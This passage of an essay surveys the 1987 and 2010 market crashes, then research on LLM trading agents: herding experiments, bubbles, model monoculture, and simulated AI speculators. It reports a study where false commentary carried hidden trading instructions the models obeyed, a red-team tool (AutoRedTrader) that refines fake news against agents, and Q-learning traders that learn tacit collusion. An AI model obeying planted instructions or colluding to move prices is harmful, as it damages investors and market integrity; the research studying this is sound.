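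A rough calculation shows how far the insurers' sales had to lower prices for the spiral to sustain itself. If they had to sell $12 billion after a 10% fall, every 1% fall added $1.2 billion of sales. The spiral would grow if those sales lowered prices by more than another 1%, or about 0.8% per $1 billion. At that rate, the roughly $6 billion the insurers sold on 19 October would have caused about 5 percentage points of the 22.6% fall. That seems plausible for a group that accounted for about 15% of all trading in the two markets, but the records are not enough to confirm it or rule it out. The calculation also assumes that the insurers followed their models promptly, which they did not.

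Sales can do more damage if other investors don't know the reason for them. The economist Sanford Grossman had argued before the crash that copied puts hide information. If investors had bought real puts, rising put prices would have shown how many of them wanted protection, and other investors could have set money aside to buy in a fall. Gerard Gennotte and Leland later showed in a model that fairly small sales can cause a crash if other investors mistake them for a sign of bad news. Announcing the sales in advance would reduce this confusion, but it would also help traders who want to sell ahead of the insurers, as some did in 1987.

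Soros, in *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, objected to the emphasis on liquidity. He thought that beyond a certain point liquidity, or the illusion of it, does harm by encouraging investors to follow trends. By September 1988 there were so many explanations of the crash that Grundfest, an SEC commissioner, compiled a bibliography in *October 19* (1988). People were comparing the studies to *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses contradict one another.

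### Did the formula make itself true, then false?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that the option formula changed the prices it was supposed to describe. He borrows a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called a statement such as "I do" at a wedding performative because saying it is part of getting married. For MacKenzie, a financial model is performative if its use makes the market more like the model, and counterperformative if its use makes the market less like it. (Performative prediction is a separate, mathematical use of the word.)

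When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, options cost 30% to 40% more than the formula implied. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to supply him with prices, rang Scholes in a panic because he assumed the formula was wrong. Scholes persuaded him it was right, and Gladstein began selling the overpriced options. Black also sold traders printed sheets of theoretical prices.

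Traders could also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would justify an option's market price, known as the implied volatility. Since volatility is a property of the share, all options on the same share should have the same implied volatility. Black taught his subscribers to look for pairs where it differed, buy the option with the lower implied volatility and sell the other. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested the formula by checking whether implied volatilities matched, and they broadly did. This may be partly because traders had been using the formula to remove the discrepancies he was looking for.

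The formula stopped fitting option prices closely after the 1987 crash. Rubinstein and Jens Jackwerth later calculated that, under the formula's assumptions, the one-day fall in futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since the crash, options that protect against large falls have cost more than the formula implies. If portfolio insurance made the crash worse, the formula's users helped cause an event that its assumptions practically ruled out, and so helped end its close fit with prices.

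Option prices might have moved towards the formula even if traders had not used it. The new exchange replaced private deals with standard contracts and let professionals compete, which would have reduced inflated prices anyway. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can fully separate the two effects, because the formula and the exchange arrived at almost the same time. The matching implied volatilities are stronger evidence of the formula's influence than the fall in prices. Competition could have made all options cheaper without making their implied volatilities match, since traders needed the formula to calculate them. A better test would compare options that appeared on Black's sheets with similar ones that did not.

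The counterperformative half of the argument depends on whether portfolio insurance made the 1987 crash worse, which is still disputed. If the crash would have been just as bad without it, the higher price of protection shows only that traders had learned that crashes happen.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

By 2010 computers were making the trades as well as calculating them. The E-mini is an electronic S&P 500 futures contract, worth about $50,000 at the time. The main official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the stock-market regulator (SEC).

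| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager starts an automatic sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders begin selling what they have bought, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
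| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 | The automatic sale ends |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Markets were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, from almost $6 billion in the morning. The New York Times reported that officials had identified the fund manager as Waddell & Reed. The firm wanted to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using several programs and some manual trading.

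The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders and other short-term traders. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them in roughly three minutes. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though investors who wanted to keep the contracts had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, which the report calls a "hot-potato" effect. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

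Arbitrageurs had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, as in 1987, so the fall reached the stock market within minutes. Many firms that normally quote share prices had programs that paused automatically after a large move. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been some disaster they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, while others withdrew altogether.

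Some orders to sell "at the market" could then be matched only with placeholder quotes, which firms post far from the real price to fulfil a formal duty to quote. A few shares traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. The Dow had fallen nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, briefly wiping out $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). By the close, the main indices were down only about 3%.

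### What the account records show

The best evidence on the fast traders comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017). They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, with codes identifying the buyer's and seller's accounts. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded throughout the day but ended it with almost no position. They called the 16 most active of these "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". They based these labels on the three days before the crash, so an account kept its label even if it behaved differently on 6 May.

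The 16 fast accounts accounted for about a third of trading volume before the crash, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Including the market makers, the total stayed below 6,000, less than a tenth of the fund's order. Their heavy trading made the market look able to absorb far more than they would hold.

Kirilenko and colleagues then compared second-by-second changes in these holdings with changes in price. The fast traders sold as prices fell, but the researchers found no significant change from calmer days in the relationship between their holdings and price. That relationship did change for the market makers, and fewer of them traded.

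Fast traders' usual strategy also differed from that of a traditional market maker, who buys from people in a hurry to sell and waits for the price to recover. In the three days before the crash, fast traders made 34% of all purchases that accepted another trader's offer to sell, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the lowest offer price rose. They often took old offers just before slower traders could update them.

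The fast traders may still have done harm. A habit of selling holdings quickly may cause no trouble when other buyers are waiting, but it can push prices down when they are not. In a 2011 draft, also called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The fall also lasted only 13 minutes, so a modest change in behaviour is hard to detect, and the data leave out orders that never led to a trade.

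### The exchange's objections and the Sarao case

Some people in the industry doubted the official account, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, defended both its market and the fund manager in a statement on the day the report came out. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales, and it made more than half its sales while prices were rising.

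These figures are compatible with the official CFTC–SEC report, which also says that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. But total volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when fast traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The report also counts net sales by accounts that ended the day with a substantial position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts, and buyers of the same kind bought about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 therefore made up more than 40% of these net sales. Without them, net sales and purchases by such accounts would have been roughly equal, although some of the buyers may have come in only because prices had fallen.

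Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offer another explanation, that the link between E-minis and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down, much as arbitrage did in 1987. David Easley and colleagues found unusually one-sided trading in the hours before the crash, but critics have questioned whether their measure gave any warning. The data company Nanex claimed that the selling fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

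In April 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places orders without intending to trade, so that other people see more supply or demand than exists. According to prosecutors, Sarao's fake sell orders on 6 May were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

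Sarao's guilty plea established that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. According to the prosecutors, he switched off his main spoofing program about five minutes before prices hit bottom. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest (a former SEC commissioner) and Gregory Laughlin studied the individual orders and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. They found the original explanation, a large order in a fragile market, consistent with the data.

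In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators had concluded the same. The official report is hard to read that way, since it places the first of two liquidity crises in E-mini futures.

### What speed did, and what shared rules did

Prices collapsed in 1987 because so many investors had adopted similar rules for selling after a fall. Speed was a lesser problem, since portfolio insurers took days to sell and never sold as much as their models required. If they had sold faster, the worst day might only have come sooner. Their slowness also did harm, because it let other traders anticipate the remaining sales.

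The large order in 2010 came from one firm, so a shared selling rule does not explain it. The pace of the sale probably mattered a great deal, because the same firm had earlier sold as much over five hours without a comparable crash, although the market may have been calmer that day. Speed also helps explain the rebound, because the five-second pause in trading was too short for most people to react but long enough for computers to send new buy orders. Most shares recovered within about 15 minutes, whereas the Dow took almost two years to regain its 1987 peak.

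Similar rules did matter among the firms that might have bought. The fast traders all kept their holdings small, so they mostly sold to one another. The firms quoting share prices all stopped after large price moves, and many stopped at the same time because they were watching the same markets. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself against bad data or heavy losses. Slower trading would have given other buyers more time to arrive, but it would not have made the fast traders willing to hold 75,000 contracts.

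### An AI agent that counts its own sales as liquidity

Suppose that an AI agent has to sell a large position and limits itself to 9% of the previous minute's volume, as the program did in 2010. Other people's trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute. Each contract the agent sells changes hands k times, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. For simplicity, all of those trades happen within the minute. If the agent sells S contracts a minute, its own sales add kS to the volume, and the pace settles where

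S = 0.09 × (20,000 + kS)

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Agent's sales per minute | Total volume per minute | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 | 21,978 | 9% |
| 5 | 3,273 | 36,364 | 9% |
| 10 | 18,000 | 200,000 | 9% |

The same number of people want to keep the contracts in every row, but the agent sells nine times as fast in the last row as in the first. It would also appear well behaved, because its share of the volume never rises above 9%. If k is more than about 11, sales grow every minute until the agent has nothing left to sell. CME Group defended the 2010 order by arguing that a target of 9% of volume let it adapt to the market's liquidity. In this example, the target makes the agent sell faster even though liquidity has not improved.

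The problem gets worse if several agents use the same rule, because each counts the others' sales as part of the market. A firm that tested its agent alone would not discover this. With k at 5, one agent sells 3,273 contracts a minute, two agents sell 18,000 each, and with three the pace never levels off.

An agent could learn the rule from past trades without anyone programming it in. On most days volume is a good sign of liquidity, because both are high when many investors want to trade. But volume can also be high when liquidity is low, if the same contracts are circulating among traders who don't want to keep them. Past data may contain few examples of this, particularly from days when the agent's own orders were large.

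Subtracting the agent's own sales from the volume would help only a little, because most of the extra volume comes from other traders reselling what it sold. A better signal is how far the price falls for each contract sold, and whether it recovers afterwards. Moving the price usually requires real trades, so this is harder for spoofers to fake than the number of orders waiting to buy, which almost disappeared in 2010. The agent would slow down as its sales became more costly, and a minimum price would stop it if the measure failed.

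This works only if the agent is free to wait. The fund manager in 2010 could probably have taken all afternoon to sell, but the portfolio insurers had promised their clients a floor, which became harder to keep the longer they delayed. An AI agent instructed to keep a portfolio above $90 million would be in the same position. Even if it measured liquidity perfectly, it might not be able to sell in time. Before buying the shares, it would therefore have to estimate how much it could sell in a crash while everyone else with a similar floor was selling too.

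## Do AI traders built on similar models act alike?

The programs that sold shares in 1987 and 2010 followed rules their designers had written down. An LLM trader instead reads prices, news and instructions and then decides, so researchers have to test LLM traders to find out whether a hundred of them would sell on the same morning. Two Federal Reserve economists found that LLMs copy other traders less than finance professionals do. A team mostly from MIT found that more capable LLMs trade more alike. Both findings can be true of the same models, though they seem to conflict.

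### A test of herding

In 2009 the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment with 32 financial professionals in London. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated it with LLMs in place of the professionals.

Eight participants trade one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each gets a private signal, either white (suggesting 100) or blue (suggesting 0), that is right 70% of the time. In every round, all participants say what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A computer then picks one of them to trade, and the price moves in response.

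Asking about both colours shows whether a trader uses the signal. A trader who buys on white and sells on blue is following it. One who buys on both is ignoring it. That trader is herding if most earlier trades were buys, and acting as a contrarian if most were sells.

In one version of the game, everybody knows that news has changed the asset's value. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase, and reaches 84 after a second. A trader who then sees blue should value the asset at 70 and sell. Herding is never profitable because the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed.

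In the other version, the market maker who sets the price thinks there is only a 15% chance of any news, so each early purchase raises the price by only about 4 points. The traders know there is news, because they would have no signal without it. After two purchases the price is about 58. A trader who sees blue can infer that the two buyers probably saw white, and so should value the asset at about 69, which makes buying profitable even though it goes against the trader's own signal.

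The table shows the percentage of decisions of each type, with the LLM figures averaged over four models. The breakdown of the professionals' herding comes from Hansen and Lee (2026), a presentation also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

| Decision | Professionals, news certain | LLMs, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | LLMs, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
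| Follows the signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follows one colour, stays out on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Herds | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Acts as a contrarian | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Same trade on both colours, no majority to follow | 5.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Stays out on both colours | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trades against the signal | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The LLMs never herded. When news was uncertain, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions, so following one's own signal, which Hansen and Lee call "rational", was not always the best choice.

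The results changed little when the instructions described the model as a finance professional trained to maximise profits for the firm, or as a rational agent using all available information to maximise its payoff. Raising the stakes to £1 million per unit of the experiment's currency also made little difference.

The models began to herd only after the researchers told them when theory favoured herding. In the version with uncertain news, they then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Herding was now the best choice in 82% of decisions, probably because each herd made the trading history more one-sided, so the models still missed many chances. They also made some contrarian trades, which never pay in this version.

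Hansen and Lee treat these hints as a stand-in for the fine-tuning that a financial firm would do. The comparison is loose, because a firm can train a model on past profits, but nobody can tell the model in advance when following the crowd will be profitable.

### Why the models ignored the other traders

The models' written explanations suggest that they ignored the crowd because they left earlier trades out of their calculations. In one round with uncertain news, earlier participants had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, which is correct only for a trader who has seen no trades. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought on either signal.

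The same omission explains the contrarian trades when news was certain. A model that never values the asset above 70 will sell at any price above 70, whatever its signal.

This makes the low rate of herding look less secure, since it came from a mistake that a better model might not make. A model that used the trading history correctly would herd whenever herding was profitable. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all far behind the best models of late 2026. The models' explanations also don't fully account for their trades. When news was uncertain, the two Claude models calculated the value from the signal alone in more than 99% of their explanations. Llama 3 did so in fewer than 5%, but still followed its signal every time.

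The models did as well as before when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the researchers swapped the colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If a firm had run a thousand copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have made the same errors without looking at what the others did.

LLMs may also follow the crowd more readily when its opinion is put into words. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on LLM traders, describes a study called *Fin-Bias* in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Real trading agents read far more text like this than bare lists of other people's trades.

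### Bubbles in laboratory markets

If LLMs herd less than people, markets full of them should produce fewer bubbles. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Trading* with a design that reliably produces bubbles among human traders. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period, cash earns 5%, and after 30 periods the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend, 0.7, is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

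The researchers ran three markets for each of six LLMs, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 markets of people. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, measured as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Traders | Typical gap from fair value | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
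| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble and crash |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Prices well below fair value, then a recovery |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to fair value |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to fair value |

All six models stayed closer to fair value than people did, but half of them still produced some form of bubble. One of three markets that mixed all six models also produced a bubble, although its peak was lower than in the human markets. Mixing models therefore did not guarantee stability, even with GPT-4o and Claude among the traders. Ren and colleagues describe a much larger simulation, *TwinMarket*, in which optimistic beliefs spread among up to 1,000 LLM investors until they produced self-fulfilling bubbles.

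In Henning and colleagues' design, fair value is also unusually easy to find, because a trader can calculate it from the instructions. Traders can't do this for a share in a real company, whose price has to combine what many people know.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) tested newer models in a market where no trader could calculate the right price. Eleven buyers each knew the most they could pay, and eleven sellers each knew the least they could accept. Supply and demand balanced at $2.00, with six trades per round. In Vernon Smith's original 1962 experiment, the spread of prices around $2.00 shrank from 11.8% to 3.5% over five rounds. In the fifth round it was still 15.6% among copies of GPT-5.4 and 28.1% among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini had the narrowest spread of the models, at 11.7%.

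GPT-5.4 traders completed only two to four trades per round on average because they kept improving their offers one cent at a time instead of closing a deal. So the calm prices in *LLM Trading* may be better evidence of a model's ability to divide 0.7 by 0.05 than of how it would behave in a stock market.

### More capable models, more similar trades

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured similarity directly. They split each LLM's trade into two parts. The first is the response to the gap between price and fair value, which pushes the price toward fair value. The remainder is the response to everything else, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions.

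Like the errors of correlated models, these remainders cancel out across many traders only to the extent that they are unrelated. If each remainder has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², however many traders there are.

To estimate ρ, the researchers gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. The models they list range from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. By the formula for the effective number of independent models, even infinitely many such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

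Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. The researchers measured capability with general tests unrelated to finance. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, a pair's average score and whether both models came from the same company together accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. A trading firm that buys a second strong model from a rival supplier may therefore gain less diversity than it expects.

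The evidence for this trend is weaker than it appears, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Less capable models also tend to answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation with any other model. Averaging five answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Even if better models trade more alike only because they are less erratic, the similarity will keep rising as models improve.

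### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues then put LLMs into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random, and the price moved with the balance of purchases and sales. The LLMs received the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of fair value.

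The price stayed closer to fair value as the share of LLM traders grew. In markets with no random traders, the average gap was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depended on the size of each model's orders. For every dollar of mispricing, Gemini's were about 30% larger than Sonnet's.

Agreement helps here because the traders agree on something true. Suppose that fair value jumps from 100 to 120, and that a market made up entirely of LLMs closes a quarter of the remaining gap each round. If half the traders buy and sell at random instead, their orders roughly cancel out, and the market closes only an eighth. After five rounds the gap is $4.70 in the first market and $10.30 in the second. (These speeds are illustrative.)

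The researchers next also gave every LLM eight pieces of market commentary to read in each round. Mixed, generic comments did little harm. But when all eight comments claimed that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high, prices got worse with more LLM traders. With only LLMs trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of purely random traders.

A share that is worth $120 and trades at $100 is underpriced, but a trader who believes the false commentary values it at about $92 to $96 and sells. When the comments were mixed, every order by the LLMs pushed the price towards fair value. When the comments were false, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so, even though Sonnet was the most capable of the three.

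But the commentary also contained an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether LLMs obey instructions hidden in what they read. Obeying such instructions is a real danger for a trading agent, but a different one from believing a false rumour. The study *AutoRedTrader*, which Ren and colleagues describe, came closer to testing ordinary misinformation. It generated fake financial news and refined it according to the agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 27% changed the trade.

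Each simulated market also contained copies of only one LLM, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have coped better. In theory, mixing models removes the similarity that comes from shared training, but not from reading the same news. If every trader receives the same eight false comments, adding a second supplier's model offers protection only if that model is harder to fool.

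### Ignoring the crowd and still matching it

The Federal Reserve experiment gave every trader a separate signal. Suppose the asset is worth 100 and ten traders each follow their own 70% accurate signal. On average, seven buy and three sell, and the chance that all ten sell is about 6 in a million.

Now suppose that the ten traders are copies of one LLM, and that their "private" signal is the model's reading of the same company report. The reading is still right 70% of the time, but all ten share it, so there is a 30% chance that all ten sell. None of them has looked at the others' trades. By Hansen and Lee's definition, herding is zero in both cases.

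An LLM can therefore ignore the crowd and still match it, because it shares the crowd's model. The cause is monoculture, not herding.

Hansen and Lee suggest that reliance on private information could vary AI traders' responses to news and so reduce correlation in markets. This holds only if the information is private, as when a fund gives its agent data nobody else has. If a thousand investors paste the same article into the same chatbot, the article doesn't make their responses more varied.

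### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten LLM forecasters can be worth only about 1.4 independent ones. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. The researchers filled such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards.

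The copies' errors had an average correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70)). The market's answers were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone. Increasing the number of copies from five to 40 did not help either.

The traders answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, choosing between a true answer and a false one rather than making forecasts. Models trained on the same websites may share such misconceptions more than they share errors about next month's share prices. The figure of 1.4 also applies only to copies of one model. Across four small models from different developers, the average correlation was 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

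The paper's stronger contribution is to identify a likely cause, preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Developers use this training to make models more helpful, but it also seems to make their answers more uniform.

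Even copies of one model don't always make the same decision. In the redemption game discussed earlier, copies of DeepSeek's model disagreed when the game had two reasonable answers. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls a model's randomness from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. But ten copies were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

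Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also reduced the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44. A trading firm could do this at almost no cost, but it would have less reason to do it for the market's sake, because most of the benefit of varied trading goes to everyone else.

Research on real forecasting questions supports mixing models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest standard models made closely correlated predictions, while those of Grok 4 and a specially trained open model were less correlated with the rest. The best way to allocate five forecasts was to divide them among four different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) let models review one another's forecasts before revising their own. A group of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced its error score by about 4% when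 all three had the same information, while groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

### What is known about live markets

From February to November 2026, Zhang recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, mostly in technology. This record is the closest thing to a live measurement of whether AI traders act alike. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while a vote of independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

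These figures probably overstate how similar the models' reasoning is. When three models nearly always recommend buying, they are right or wrong together even if their reasons differ. Zhang also leaves out "hold" recommendations, so a day when Claude recommended buying and Gemini recommended holding does not count as a disagreement. Over the whole record, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, but only 1.8% of Claude's were.

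Whether the models agree on buying or selling matters as much as how strongly they agree. Even after the market had fallen over the previous month, 95.6% of the three-way calls were unanimous recommendations to buy. Investors who followed them could have inflated a bubble before a fall, and would have cushioned the fall itself until their cash ran out. A fire sale would require the models to agree on selling, which they rarely did, although a leveraged fund that had followed their advice might have to sell anyway.

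Nobody has shown that such agreement moves real prices. Zhang cites a finding that trading in companies with hard-to-read reports became more one-sided after ChatGPT's release. This could be because investors had begun to rely on the same models, but other things also changed in late 2022. Spiro looked for a similar effect on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. The human forecasts moved towards the LLMs' answers, but no more than could be explained by both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, so ordinary investors may be easier to sway.

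AI agents already trade real money on a small scale. In *Alpha Arena*, a public contest described by Ren and colleagues, six frontier models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with their own accounts, and most lost money. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket also accept automated traders. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, but there is little public data on how many financial firms let an agent place orders without a person's approval. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, and the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

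Similarity among AI agents can affect markets even if the agents aren't allowed to trade. If portfolio managers at fifty firms ask the same two or three models about the same stock, the orders the managers place themselves may become more alike, and this wouldn't show up in records of automated trading.

The BIS, the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank are building their own test. *Project Logos* (2026) will simulate a financial market in which LLMs manage portfolios, compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. Allocating a portfolio is closer to what investment firms do than guessing whether one asset is worth 0 or 100. As of June 2026, the project was still under way and had not published any results.

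A simulation will not show how similar real firms' agents are. Ren and colleagues found no study that records coordination between agents across firms in a live market. Standard statistical measures of herding would be easy to apply, but the data are missing because exchanges record who placed an order and not which model suggested it.

If firms kept that information, regulators could use software updates to test whether sharing a model makes firms trade alike. When a supplier replaces the model behind a service, every firm using it switches at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to the market. A regulator could check whether those firms' trades shifted together in the following days while other firms' trades did not. If so, the shared model would be the likely cause, since both groups were reading the same news.

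## AI traders that learn to move prices

The LLM traders in those experiments reacted to prices, news and instructions. A trader whose orders are large enough to move the price can also consider that effect and how other people will react to it. Human traders have long profited this way. Some sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987, and in July 2026 rivals shorted shares that they expected Situational Awareness to sell. In simulations, AI traders have learned similar tactics by trial and error, although nobody told them to and they could not communicate.

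### Why speculators gain by holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with four kinds of participant. In every period they trade a new contract that is about to expire, such as an option on its last day. A few speculators know exactly what the contract will pay. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. A third group ignores the news, buying when the price is below the contract's long-run average value and selling when it is above. The market maker, who sets the price, sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It tries to keep its own holdings small and the price close to the true value.

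Suppose that the contract will pay $112, its average value is $100, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 contracts that two speculators buy. (These numbers are illustrative and leave out the noise traders for now.)

| What the speculators do | Contracts bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 and 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 and $16,000 |
| Act as a cartel | 3,000 and 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 and $18,000 |
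| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

When both traders buy 4,000, neither can gain by changing its order alone. If they agreed to buy less, each would earn $2,000 more, but the price would be $6 below the true value instead of $4. This cartel is unstable, because either member can earn more for one period by buying extra.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits move from the competitive level towards the cartel level. If each speculator bought 3,500 contracts, each would earn $17,500, which is 75% of the way.

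### A learned threat of punishment

Speculators who meet repeatedly can sustain the cartel by threatening to return to competition. Everyone trades cautiously as long as the price moves only moderately, but if it moves too far, they assume that somebody has cheated and compete for a while. In the example, cheating earns an extra $2,250 once and costs $2,000 in each period of competition that follows, so two such periods are enough to deter a speculator who values future profits almost as much as present ones.

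The threat works only if speculators can detect cheating from the price. One speculator's extra purchases raise the price from $106 to $107.50, which stands out if noise traders usually move it by 50 cents but not if they move it by $10. Dou and colleagues prove that the threat also fails if too few investors ignore the news. The market maker then focuses on inferring the true value from orders, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and the price reveals too little about what each of them did.

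The researchers then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, like the simulated investors that ran on a fund. Each program again keeps a score for every action in every situation, which here consists of the last price, the last contract's true value and the current contract's true value. Unlike the fund investors' scores, these also count future profits:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + ρ × best score in the next situation)

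Here α (alpha) is the weight on the latest experience and ρ (rho) is the weight on future profits. The last term lets a program learn when a trade that is profitable today leads to a worse situation tomorrow.

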